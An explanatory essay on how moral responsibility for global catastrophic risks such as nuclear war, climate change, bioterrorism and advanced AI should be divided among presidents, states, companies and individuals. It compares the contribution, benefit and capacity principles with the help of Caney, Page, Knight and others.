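# Power and responsibility for global catastrophic risk

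## Power, responsibility and catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event or process that would cause serious harm worldwide, up to human extinction. Examples include nuclear war, extreme climate change and a disaster caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and ordinary people all play some part in creating or reducing these risks, but some can do far more than others. Many writers on ethics and policy conclude that those with more power have a greater responsibility to help prevent such catastrophes.

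Only the president of the United States can order a US nuclear strike. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, dates the first written form of this "sole authority" to 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. Senior officers may give advice, but once the president has decided, they must pass on the order and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). An ordinary voter, by contrast, can only vote every few years, write letters, march and give money. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

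The president presumably owes more than a voter does towards preventing nuclear war, but saying so doesn't explain how their responsibilities differ or why. The president might owe a larger amount of the same thing, or something different in kind. The reason might be what earlier presidents did, or what the current one could do now.

### What counts as the risk

Definitions of global catastrophic risk vary a little. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) count a risk as globally catastrophic if it involves a disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control, significant harm on a global scale (such as a large and sudden fall in population), or the failure of critical global systems. They keep "existential risk" for human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The US Congress made a similar distinction in a 2022 law, quoted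 in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). The distinction matters more for deciding how much effort a risk deserves than for deciding who should make that effort, so "global catastrophic risk" can cover extinction here too.

"Risk" is also ambiguous. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, list several technical senses, including the unwanted event, its probability, and its expected value, which combines probability with how bad the event would be. Expected value is the most helpful for dividing responsibility because it covers both ways an agent can add to a risk. A state may make an accidental war more likely by keeping its missiles on high alert, or may make the war worse without changing its probability by doubling its arsenal.

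### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose a faulty chip sets off a false missile warning. The chip is causally responsible for the alarm, but nobody would blame it. The contractor who skipped the tests bears backward-looking responsibility, which means she is answerable for something already done or allowed and can be blamed or held liable for it. The general who takes over the warning system next month bears forward-looking responsibility, which means he has a duty to prevent another false alarm whether or not he is to blame for the situation.

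Different kinds of moral responsibility require different kinds of control. For blame, van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, require that the act came from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons, and that the outcome depended in the right way on the act. Asking someone to account for herself requires only a reasonable suspicion that she had control. Forward-looking responsibility depends on what the agent can still affect. Here they draw on the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who takes "seeing to it" that something happens to mean satisfying oneself that some process will bring it about, checking on that process from time to time, and changing it if it stops working. The agent doesn't have to do the job in person, and if she does all of this, she has met her responsibility even if the disaster happens.

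Forward-looking responsibility matters most here, partly because the catastrophe has not happened yet and partly because its causes are often so spread out. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) examined the problem of spread-out causes using clothing sweatshops. The retailer J.C. Penney buys through an American importer, which passes the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hires a contractor, which farms the work out to factories and, through them, to people sewing at home. Factory owners can say, with some truth, that competition leaves them little choice. This is structural injustice, unjust harm that many people and institutions produce by acting within shared rules and habits, often without any of them intending it. Young still blamed the thugs who beat workers and the managers who hired them. But she argued that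 everyone whose actions contribute to the process, including shoppers, shares a forward-looking duty to change it, which they can fulfil only by acting together. How much each owes depends partly on their power to influence the process.

Climate change looks a good deal like this. A nuclear launch hardly does, since one identifiable person decides.

Duties also differ in whose conduct they concern. A power company that shuts its coal plant carries out a first-order responsibility, a duty to reduce the risk oneself or to bear the cost of reducing it. A parliament that taxes carbon to get power companies to shut their coal plants carries out a second-order responsibility, a duty to see that others carry out their first-order ones. Onora O'Neill drew this distinction and Simon Caney applied it to climate change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice*. The same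 entry distinguishes acting from paying, since a poor country might have a duty to switch to clean energy while a rich one has a duty to pay for it. It also includes negative second-order duties, which are duties not to obstruct others in carrying out their first-order responsibilities. The standard example of a breach is fossil-fuel companies working to undermine climate policy.

The voter commands no missiles, so nearly all her duties regarding a launch are second-order: to vote, to campaign, and to press Congress for a different procedure. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, goes further and argues that individuals, as well as states, owe participation in a civil society that crosses borders. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about emissions raises an objection to these duties. He excused individuals from cutting their own emissions because one person's emissions make no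 difference, yet he still wanted them to campaign. Avram Hiller pointed out that one person's vote almost certainly makes no difference either, so the argument, if it works at all, also excuses people from voting. Hiller himself rejects the argument because a small act can still carry an expected harm. The voter may also bear some blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* faults Young's model for playing down the culpability of the American people, as a political collective, in re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war.

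### Kinds of power

Power here means the ability to cause a harm, to prevent it, or to make others act. One agent often has all three abilities, so it is easy to forget that an agent can have one without the others.

The American president can start a nuclear war but cannot give an order that would stop the Russian president from starting one. People who contribute less to a catastrophe can also be unable to prevent it. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, each unaware of the others, pour a substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. All three took part in the poisoning, but if any one of them had held back, the other two doses would still have poisoned the lake.

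Agencies that work on planetary defence, the effort to find and deflect asteroids that might strike the Earth, can try to prevent an impact but have no part in causing it. Harry Truman's power over the bombing of Hiroshima was also largely the power to prevent it. General Leslie Groves drafted the directive to drop the bomb, and the Secretary of War and the Army chief of staff approved it. Knight-Boyle finds that Truman did not initiate the order, but that he could have prevented the bombing and chose not to.

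Leverage is the ability to change what other agents do through one's relations with them. Big clothing retailers, for example, rarely own the factories that supply them. They don't lock the fire exits and can't unlock them themselves, but the factories depend on their orders, so a retailer could change conditions there by changing its terms.

The president's power to cause a nuclear war consists almost entirely of making others act. An order travels through a command network of perhaps 250 ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and officers then carry it out. The president could launch nothing if they refused, so they have some power to prevent a strike, though they are under orders not to use it.

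### Whether a state or a company can owe anything

Many of the agents that matter here are states and companies. These can be collective agents, meaning organisations that can decide and act as a body and so may hold duties. In *Group Responsibility*, Christian List (2019) judges such bodies by the same criteria as a person, namely whether they can make judgments about right and wrong and be guided by them, have the information they need, and control their choices. Unlike a crowd of pedestrians caught in a stampede, a company can meet these criteria, because it has a procedure for turning many opinions into one decision, ways of finding out what its products do, and a board that can consider the safer option and reject it. Organisations can also outlive their members, so on one view of past emissions, a country that burned coal a century ago should pay now, although the people who burned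 it are dead. List worries that if organisations are not treated as responsible, nobody will be responsible for part of the harm they do. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died, and an inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company. Yet no individual bore legal responsibility on anything like the scale of the harm, and the company itself did not count as a possible culprit.

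One objection is that only people can owe anything, and that talk of what a company believes or intends is a figure of speech. Anthony Quinton held that saying the working class is determined to resist a law just means that most workers are. List's counterexample is a court of three judges deciding a breach-of-contract case in which the defendant is liable only if three conditions all hold. Each judge thinks a different condition fails, so each would clear the defendant. But a majority affirms every condition, so a court that votes condition by condition finds him liable, though no judge thinks he is. Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, replies that members act strategically and so control what their group comes to think. In List's court, any judge who foresaw the verdict could block it by switching one vote. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, argues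 that even if some groups are moral agents, the large business corporation is not among them. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, remarks that not even God could send the International Monetary Fund to hell. That is a good objection to the idea that an organisation deserves to suffer, but a forward-looking duty requires only that it take in reasons and act on them. Moen's and Strudler's objections are more serious. Anyone they persuade can still restate "the state owes" as a set of duties on the people who run, authorise and design the state, but, as in the ferry case, the individual shares may not add up to the whole duty.

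### Four claims in one

"More power, more responsibility" can mean that the powerful owe more because they cause more of the risk, gain more from the activity that creates it, can do more to reduce it, or have more influence over others. Each version combines a factual claim with a moral one, and either claim can be wrong.

The moral halves of the versions about causing, gaining and being able correspond to three principles. Under the contribution principle ("polluter pays" in climate ethics), those who cause more of a risk owe more towards reducing it. Under the benefit principle, those who gain more from a risky activity owe more towards reducing its risk. Under the capacity principle ("ability to pay" in climate ethics), those more able to reduce a risk, or to pay for reducing it, owe more. The claim about moving others rests on leverage. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr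 (2020) reaches a similar list by asking why people who take part in an injustice seem to owe something. He adds communal ties with the victims, a ground unrelated to power.

The versions differ considerably on how much responsibility the president and the voter bear. A president who took office yesterday built none of the warheads, so the contribution principle assigns most of the responsibility to the state. If the arsenal does deter attack, it protects the voter about as much as the president, so the benefit principle barely separates them. Capacity separates them enormously, since the president can change how ready the forces are to fire and can decide whom to consult before firing. Leverage does too, because a president can bargain with rival governments, while the voter can write to her representative.

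If an agent's duty comes from contributing to a risk or benefiting from it, power is only evidence of that duty. Powerful agents may tend to cause more and gain more (a chapter in the volume by Beard and colleagues calls climate change a "tragedy of the elite" for this reason), but a powerful agent that had done neither would owe nothing extra. If the duty comes from capacity or leverage, power itself creates it, and an agent that neither caused the risk nor gained from it can still owe a great deal. A small, nearly bankrupt laboratory working with a dangerous virus would owe much on the contribution principle and little on the capacity principle.

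### The order of the work

The first step in dividing responsibility for a particular risk, or judging a division that a government or company proposes, is to identify the agents who create the risk and those who could reduce it. The next is to choose a basis for assigning responsibility, such as contribution or capacity, because different bases may pick out different agents. Shares can be measured only after that choice, because it settles whether to count emissions, profits or national income. The shares must then be turned into tasks, with some agents acting and others paying or enforcing. Some agents will default, and the rest must decide whether to do the missing work themselves, put pressure on the defaulters, or accept a lower target.

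Van de Poel and Sand observe that people sometimes take responsibility for something beyond their control and then try to gain that control. Their examples are Nelson Mandela and Greta Thunberg, but a government or an AI company can reason the same way. The result may be a concentration of power, in which a few people or organisations can decide matters for many with little to check them. American nuclear launch authority is an example. Truman, who had no hand in drafting the Hiroshima order, took control over the use of the bomb in August 1945, and his successors inherited sole authority to order its use.

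## Finding who creates the risk and who could reduce it

One way to find the agents behind a risk is to work backwards from the catastrophe, listing what would have to happen, who controls each step and who could block it. For a nuclear war that starts with a false alarm, the list might look like this.

| What has to happen | Who controls it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles stand ready to fire within minutes | The governments that keep them on alert | The same governments, and the legislatures that fund the missiles |
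| A warning system reports an attack that is not happening | The armed forces and their contractors | Operators who check the report against other evidence |
| A leader orders a launch | The president, in the American case | Advisers, but only by persuasion |
| Officers pass on the order and carry it out | The officers | The officers, by refusing |
| The other side fires back | Its leader | Its leader, and anyone who can convince that leader the launch was a mistake |
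| Smoke from burning cities cools the climate and harvests fail | Nobody, once the cities are burning | Governments and companies that have stored food or can produce it with little sunlight |

The agents who could block the last step may have had no part in starting the war, so looking only for those who caused it would miss them. *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (Jones, 2023) describes two frameworks that help to find such agents. Avin and colleagues classify risks by the systems essential to survival that would fail, the way the damage would spread worldwide, and the failures that would let it happen. Liu, Lauta and Maas consider people's vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazard, since a failed harvest, for example, kills far more people where nobody has stored grain.

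The full catastrophe requires every step in the table, so an agent who reliably blocks one step can prevent the worst. Climate change works differently, because emissions from many sources add up. If one coal company closes, everyone else's emissions continue, so no agent can prevent the whole harm alone. A list for climate change therefore has to cover the agents behind each large source. For coal, these include the agents who license and finance the mine, extract the coal and burn it.

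### Kemp's thesis

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the same few kinds of institution lie behind most catastrophic risks. In a 2021 BBC article, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power", as quoted by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he calls the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry "agents of doom", and denies that humanity as a whole or human nature is to blame. Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer have also argued for more democratic control over decisions about such risks.

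These institutions probably don't want a catastrophe. They accept the risk because they keep the profits while the public bears most of the possible harm, and because a rival might gain if they held back. Their power also helps them hide the danger. Fossil fuel companies, for example, knew about global warming for decades while they funded campaigns to mislead the public about it.

Kemp claims that the institutions are few, that they are secretive, and that nobody can check them. Counting the institutions can test only the first claim.

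### How few institutions there are

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In January 2026 they held an estimated 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles and available for use, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the same yearbook, puts the combined American and Russian share at about 83% of usable warheads and almost 86% of all warheads, including retired ones.

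The number of warheads a country has is a better guide to how bad a war could be than to who might start one. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads by SIPRI's estimate, about 0.6% of the usable total, but its leader could still start a nuclear war. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both countries are among the seven that share the remaining 17% of usable warheads. For a war that starts with a false alarm, the number of warheads on high alert is a better guide to who might start it. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, and nearly all of them are American or Russian.

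Fossil fuel production is less concentrated. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports the latest figures from Carbon Majors, a database that traces emissions to the producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. The number of companies behind half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide fell to 32, from 36 a year earlier. The five largest emitters (Saudi Aramco, Coal India, CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Gazprom) accounted for 18%. States control all five and own 16 of the top 20. The five largest investor-owned companies, among them ExxonMobil and Shell, together accounted for 5.5%. Since the Industrial Revolution, 178 producers have generated 70% of fossil carbon dioxide, and 22 of them have generated a third of it.

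State-owned companies produced 54% of the 2024 emissions, according to Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*. Countries that opposed a roadmap for phasing out fossil fuels at the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025 controlled 17 of the top 20 emitters. Governments therefore ultimately make the decisions for much of the industry. Listing Saudi Arabia and Aramco, its state-owned oil company, as two independent agents probably counts one decision-maker twice.

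The producers' shares also include a lot of emissions from other people's activities. Carbon Majors attributes to each company the emissions from its own operations and from burning the fuel it sells. When a commuter burns a tank of ExxonMobil's petrol, the carbon dioxide counts towards ExxonMobil's total. One could just as well assign it to the commuter or to the country where she drives. Jones gives figures for both alternatives. The United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emitted from 1751 to 2017, and the European Union and the United Kingdom produced another 22%. The richest tenth of the world's people by income accounted for 52% of emissions from 1990 to 2015, and the poorest half for 7%.

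Each of these counts can be correct, but adding them together would count the same tonne three times. Each also identifies a different agent, with its own way of reducing emissions. The company can leave coal in the ground, the government can tax it, and the commuter can take the train if there is one. The company has less control than its share of emissions suggests, because if ExxonMobil stopped drilling, its competitors would replace at least some of the oil.

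Kemp's thesis fits nuclear weapons much better than it fits climate change. He could reply that a company's board can close a coalfield, whereas no single customer has a noticeable effect on the climate. He would be right about single customers, but the richest tenth of humanity is hundreds of millions of people, who can hardly count as a small, secretive group.

It also fits advanced AI fairly well at present. The number of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends on how close to the leader a company must be to count. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest publicly available models. A looser test would add Meta, SpaceX's AI division and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, for a total of at least seven. These companies decide what to train and release, but chip makers, investors and governments could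 each block them at some step.

The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Kristensen and Korda report that nuclear-armed states are becoming more secretive. Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal, and France announced in March 2026 that it would also stop. New START, under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Fossil fuel companies kept quiet about what they knew about climate change, but their output is not secret, and Carbon Majors has production data going back to 1854.

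### Few strong actors or many weak ones

Other writers attribute more of the risk to many small actors. The astronomer Martin Rees warned in *Our Final Century* that individuals and small groups with advanced technology might pose a greater threat than governments. Jones borrows Rees's phrase "error and terror" for the view that such people could cause a catastrophe by accident or out of malice.

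So far, few people seem to have had both the wish and the means to destroy humanity. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that most terrorists have goals that need humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying global society. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked people with sarin gas, may not have wanted human extinction. Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they expected to survive an apocalypse and hold power in Japan. In 2023 Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman searched the literature for terrorist groups that both wanted to destroy humanity and could do it, and found none. They did find groups that might have been able to sabotage an effort to prevent a catastrophe, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. A list of who creates the risk may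 therefore need to include groups too weak to cause a catastrophe themselves.

*Who Should We Fear More* (2020), by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, uses a mathematical model to compare weak and powerful actors as sources of a biological attack. An attacker must complete a chain of steps, such as working out a method, testing it, avoiding arrest and reaching people worldwide. The model has many weak actors and a few powerful ones. An actor's chance of completing each step follows an S-shaped curve as power increases. It stays low for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off for powerful ones.

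The chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step, so weak actors are much less likely to complete it than their chances at any single step suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand weak actors each have a 10% chance at every step, while one strong actor has a 90% chance. With five steps, each weak actor succeeds one time in 100,000, so all thousand together average 0.01 successful attacks, while the strong actor averages 0.59. If an attack happens, the strong actor is about 59 times as likely to have carried it out as all the weak actors combined.

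With only two steps, the result reverses. Each weak actor now has a 1% chance of success, so a thousand of them average ten successes, compared with 0.81 for the strong actor. Sandberg and Nelson find the same reversal in their model as the number of steps falls. They also find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits attackers most. Whoever guards that step, perhaps a company that screens synthetic DNA orders, has far more power to prevent an attack than their size would suggest.

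The model only partly supports Kemp. It describes actors who intend to cause a biological attack, whereas most of the institutions he names seek profit or military advantage. It also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, since it identifies the probable attacker only on the assumption that an attack has succeeded. It does show that weak actors' large numbers don't make them the main danger if the task is long and difficult.

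One person in the right job can also be a powerful actor, and a list that names only states and companies will miss such people. A laboratory scientist, for example, may have pathogens, equipment and colleagues' trust that no outsider could get. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that some of the worst atrocities happened because malevolent people, such as Hitler and Stalin, held great institutional power. They want better ways to keep such people out of office.

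### If the technology spreads

Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have access to a "doomsday button", and each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade is over 99%.

If each of the 500 people has a 1% chance of having an accident during the decade, and the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody has one is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one accident is therefore about 99.3%. With nine people, one for each nuclear-armed state, it would be about 9%, and with 69 it would be about 50%.

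The result depends heavily on the accidents being independent. If the only possible accident were a fault that set off all 500 buttons together, the chance of an accident would be 1%. Real accidents are probably partly correlated, because people with the same equipment and training tend to make the same mistakes.

The more people have the button, the less each of them can do to reduce the risk. If one of the 500 became perfectly careful, the chance of disaster would fall only from 99.343% to 99.336%. A supplier who gave the button to 50 people instead of 500 would cut the chance to about 39%. So if dangerous technology spread widely, Kemp's thesis would no longer be true of who triggers catastrophes, though it might still be true of who makes them possible. A few laboratories and companies would still have invented the technology and decided to release it. They could do the most to prevent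 a disaster before the release, because afterwards they could not make everyone forget how the technology works.

Accidents matter partly because they need no motive. Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that far more agents might cause a disaster by mistake than would do so on purpose. Screening out malicious people would do little to prevent these mistakes.

Sources differ on how far biology is moving in this direction. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models what might happen if AI gave many more people the skills to plan an attack. In one scenario, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. According to the essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, bioterrorism is rare mainly because of technological limits, and if those limits disappeared, most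 of the risk would probably come from poorly resourced attackers. In a passage Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, warn that attention to the "lone wolf" leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

These positions differ mostly over how quickly AI will remove the difficult steps in an attack. In the model, strong actors are the more likely source of an attack while it requires many steps, and weak actors become more likely as the number of steps falls. A list of dangerous agents drawn up a few years ago could therefore already be out of date.

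### Rules that hold agents in place

Jones thinks the search for mistaken or malicious people leaves out too much. She mainly criticizes the writing on error and terror, but part of her argument also applies to lists of powerful institutions. Institutions act within economic and legal systems that make some choices easy and others very hard.

Her example is climate policy in poorer countries, which face obstacles that a table of the largest emitters would not show. Under many investment agreements, a foreign company can bring a claim against a government that introduces a carbon tax or refuses a permit for fossil fuel development. A poor country has less money for its legal defence, so it may delay or abandon the policy. By 2018 developing countries were spending on average more than a tenth of their revenues on debt repayments, which left less for cutting emissions or preparing for floods.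 Intellectual property rules have also reduced imports of solar technology into countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

Jones is just as critical of accounts that blame everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord describes climate change as the sum of "small effects from the choices of everyone in the world". Jones thinks such descriptions hide the differences between countries that emitted a great deal and countries that emitted very little but will suffer more, and Kemp would agree.

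Her criticism is a good reason to extend the list, though not to abandon it. Particular people agreed to investment treaties, debts and patents, and can change them. When a government could block a step but doesn't, the next question is what stops it and who controls that obstacle. For climate change, this adds trade ministries, the International Monetary Fund and patent holders to the list, even though they may emit little themselves.

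Some pressures, however, are not created by any single actor. A frontier developer may release a model sooner than it would like because it expects a rival to release early, and the rival may be reasoning the same way. Neither company can end this race alone, so the list should also include anyone who could change the conditions for both, such as a government with authority over both companies or several governments acting together.

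The opposite problem is an agent that appears able to block a step but isn't. In 2022 Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams published interviews with 16 people from government, civil society and business in Britain, the United States and Europe about governing catastrophic risks. The interviewees saw some chance of influencing policy through agenda-setting and governance outside government, but doubted they could change the incentives of the most powerful institutions. A regulator may have the legal authority to stop a dangerous project but lack the staff to inspect it, or it may depend on the company for all its information. Before giving the regulator a duty to prevent the disaster, it is worth finding out whether it has ever stopped a project.

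## Choosing the ground for a larger share

A list of the agents who could reduce a risk doesn't show how much each of them owes. Climate ethics has the most developed answers to that question, partly because there is a financial cost to divide. *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens* (Page, 2011) cites estimates that limiting warming to 2°C would cost at least 1% of world output a year, or roughly $600 billion in 2009. Adapting to that much warming would cost another $70 to $100 billion a year. The principles of contribution, benefit and capacity each give a different reason why a rich industrial country should pay more of these costs than a poor one.

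### Contribution

Most people think that a factory owner who dumps waste in a river should pay to clean it up. Page applies the same thought to countries' emissions using three premises: agents are responsible for what they cause, polluters should bear the costs they impose on others, and a state can be responsible for what people did within its borders. It follows that each state should bear costs in proportion to its share of the greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere.

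One objection is that many emitters were excusably ignorant. A mill owner who burned coal in 1850 could not have known that he was changing the climate. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, considers six replies. The simplest is that ignorance stopped being an excuse, in 1990 according to Peter Singer and in the mid-1980s according to Eric Neumayer, but this doesn't cover earlier emissions. One could move the date back to when people first had reason to suspect a danger, but Caney doubts that they should bear as large a share as people who knew, and sees no obvious way to decide how much smaller it should be. Another reply is that countries kept emitting after they learned of the harm, so they would have done the same if they had known earlier. Caney thinks this may well be true, but that it is unfair to treat people as wrongdoers for what they would have done.

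Neumayer and the philosopher Henry Shue have suggested strict liability, under which emitters pay whether or not they could have known. Caney rejects this too. He imagines someone who steps on a spot on the ground and harms people on the other side of the world, with no way of knowing it. Making her pay seems unfair, but much less so if she gained something by stepping there. Caney therefore proposes that ignorant emitters pay, up to the amount they gained. If the mill owner's coal did £1,000 of damage and earned him £300, he would owe £300. This preserves much of the contribution principle, since industrial emitters gained a lot, but it relies partly on the benefit principle.

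The mill owner is also dead. Caney points out that half of all carbon emissions from fossil fuels and cement have occurred since the mid-1970s, so many of the emitters are still alive. Someone still has to pay for the other half. The state is one candidate, but Page notes that wars, secessions and revolutions have changed many states so much that it is doubtful whether they are still the same agents. Counting only emissions since 1990 would avoid some of these problems, but it would ignore more than 800 billion of the roughly 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted since 1750.

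Neither objection does much to excuse the nuclear-armed states. Their governments know what the warheads can do, and the people who keep missiles on alert are alive. The contribution principle also has the problem that nobody owes anything for a danger nobody caused. Caney raises this problem for the part of climate change that has natural causes, and it would also apply to an asteroid on course for the Earth.

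### Benefit

Page thinks that people can owe something for an injustice that others committed. He argues that past generations in industrial countries used more than their fair share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, and that their descendants still enjoy the proceeds. He compares these descendants to people who receive the interest on stolen property. They didn't steal anything, but they are at fault if they keep taking the interest and do nothing for the victims. Their duty ends when they have put the injustice right or when the benefits run out.

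This avoids the trouble with the dead and the ignorant, because the beneficiaries are alive and know where the money came from. However, some beneficiaries are poor. Page mentions countries that grew rich from industry and later lost their wealth, and countries that were always poor but would be even poorer if nobody had industrialised. A farmer whose children survived because of a vaccine from a foreign factory has benefited enormously from industrialisation, but charging her for it would be perverse. Page would therefore stop charging a state once it could no longer meet its people's basic needs, which is a sensible limit but comes from the capacity principle.

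Another objection is that nobody alive today has benefited from the industrial revolution. Without it, different people would have met and had different children, so none of today's people would exist. It can hardly have made them better off than they would otherwise have been. Page replies that a state's existence doesn't depend on when people are conceived, and that we can ask where the benefits should go without asking who would otherwise have been born.

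Measurement is a more serious problem for the benefit principle. Nobody can cleanly separate the wealth a country gained by burning fossil fuels from the wealth it would have had anyway. Page admits this, and concludes that the principle is plausible only in combination with others.

### Capacity

Caney begins his case for making the wealthy pay with a process of elimination. Suppose part of the harm is no living person's fault. The wealthy could pay to deal with it, the poor could, or nobody could pay and the victims would suffer the harm. In each case, some people bear a burden they did not create, so "it wasn't my fault" is no better an excuse for the wealthy than for anyone else. The wealthy also have the least to complain about, because they can pay without giving up anything important.

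A wealthy person might still ask why she has to help at all. Caney answers that if someone at the next table fell seriously ill and you were well placed to help, you should, even though you didn't cause the illness. Accepting a duty to help doesn't mean accepting an unlimited one, which is what people who resist this idea often fear.

Capacity can mean wealth, so that a state owes more the richer it is, a view Page finds in Shue. It can also mean the ability to cut emissions, so that a state owes more if it can cut them more cheaply than others can. The second measure takes account of technology and political stability as well as money, but it is harder to apply.

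Critics usually object that the capacity principle ignores who caused the problem. Page compares Australia and Germany. Australia had the higher income per person in 2006, at about $35,500 against $32,300, so each Australian would bear a slightly larger share if capacity alone counted. Yet Page's figures imply that between 1900 and 2004 Germany emitted about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each of its 2007 inhabitants, and Australia about 580. Mexico was also richer per person than South Africa, but South Africa had emitted almost three times as much per person. A defender of the principle could accept these results, but would then have to treat a careful country and a wasteful one alike whenever they were equally rich.

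Caney prefers to change the principle. He imagines two equally wealthy people who object to paying. Both can argue that taxing them would discourage growth and restrict their freedom, but only the one who acquired her wealth justly can add that she is entitled to keep it. The other has fewer reasons not to pay, so she should pay more. Caney first applies this to wealth that came from excessive emissions, but then notices that a fortune inherited from slave traders is also unjust. He concludes that the heirs of any unjust fortune should pay more, even if it had nothing to do with the climate.

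### Caney's hybrid

Caney combines the principles in a fixed order. First, people should pay for the climate change they caused, unless this would push them below a decent standard of living. The costs left over, which he calls the Remainder, come from the emissions of earlier generations, from natural changes and from the legitimate emissions of the poor. The wealthy should then cover the Remainder, and those whose wealth arose unjustly should pay more of it. He assigns these duties to companies, cities and individuals as well as states.

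Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole bill is $100 billion. Living people who can afford to pay caused $60 billion of it, so they pay that. Dead emitters caused $25 billion, nature $5 billion, and poor people $10 billion. The wealthy divide this $40 billion, the Remainder, among themselves. A wealthy person who also emitted a lot pays both for her own emissions and towards the Remainder. Caney doesn't say how much more the heir to an unjust fortune should pay than her equally rich neighbour, but he acknowledges that the principle needs a formula for this.

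Page asks why contribution should come first. Starting with capacity and using contribution only for the remainder would give countries quite different bills. His own proposal uses each principle for a different purpose. Capacity determines which countries have to pay at all, which might exempt the 58 very poor countries identified by the economist Paul Collier. Contribution then sets the shares of the rest, and benefit adjusts them up or down. Page says that this avoids ranking the principles, but contribution still largely determines how much each paying country owes.

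### Knight's three objections

In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, Knight (2011) agrees with Caney that no single principle is enough, but thinks Caney's hybrid of principles treats disadvantaged people badly in some cases and too leniently in others.

His first objection concerns people who have little choice about polluting. Someone in a very cold country has to burn more fuel to keep warm than someone in a mild one. If she is above the poverty line, under Caney's first principle she bears the same burden for each kilo of carbon as a man who simply likes powerful cars.

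The second example is about a saint and a tyrant. The saint has devoted his life to justice and emits a moderate amount of greenhouse gas. The tyrant emits less because he has bought wind turbines with gold that the Nazis stole from the saint's family. Caney's first principle makes the saint pay more than the tyrant for their emissions. Caney replied, in correspondence with Knight, that his principle would let the tyrant pay the saint's bill. Knight answers that the tyrant ought to have to pay it, but the principle lets him choose whether to pay.

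Third, Knight argues that Caney gives the poor a licence to pollute. A poor man might heat his home with coal because it is slightly cheaper than clean energy. He would owe nothing for the damage, though much of it would fall on other poor people. Caney replied that he would allow the poor only the emissions they need to be *able* to reach a decent standard of living, and would hold them responsible for how they used those emissions. Knight thinks this changes the original principle and still doesn't go far enough. If the man could reach a decent standard of living only with the small saving from coal, he could still burn as much as that required.

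The licence to pollute matters most outside climate change. Poverty may be a good reason not to charge a country for a precaution such as making its nuclear weapons safer, but the country should still have a duty to take the precaution, with someone else paying if necessary. Caney comes close to this view when he writes that poor countries would be wrong to choose high emissions if they could develop cleanly without great cost to themselves.

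Knight would replace the hybrid with a test for any proposed division. A division is better the more it raises people's overall level of advantage, the more it helps the worst off, and the more closely it matches what people get to how responsibly they have acted. This gives a more plausible answer in all three of his cases. For example, it might justify taxing the poor man's coal if the tax protected poor people as a whole. But Knight sets no weights for the three aims, so two governments could accept his test and still disagree about nearly every division. Caney's hybrid gives odd results in some cases, but a government can at least use it as a starting point.

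### Duties that come from power itself

Two other philosophers connect power with duty more directly. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argues that modern technology has enlarged what people are responsible for. Older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, dealt with people who were alive at the same time and usually nearby. Jonas thinks this was reasonable because people had little power to do lasting damage beyond that range. He illustrates this with a chorus by Sophocles in which men plough the Earth year after year without exhausting it. Now people can damage the whole biosphere and perhaps end human life. Because ethics governs action, Jonas concludes that it has to cover everything that action can now affect.

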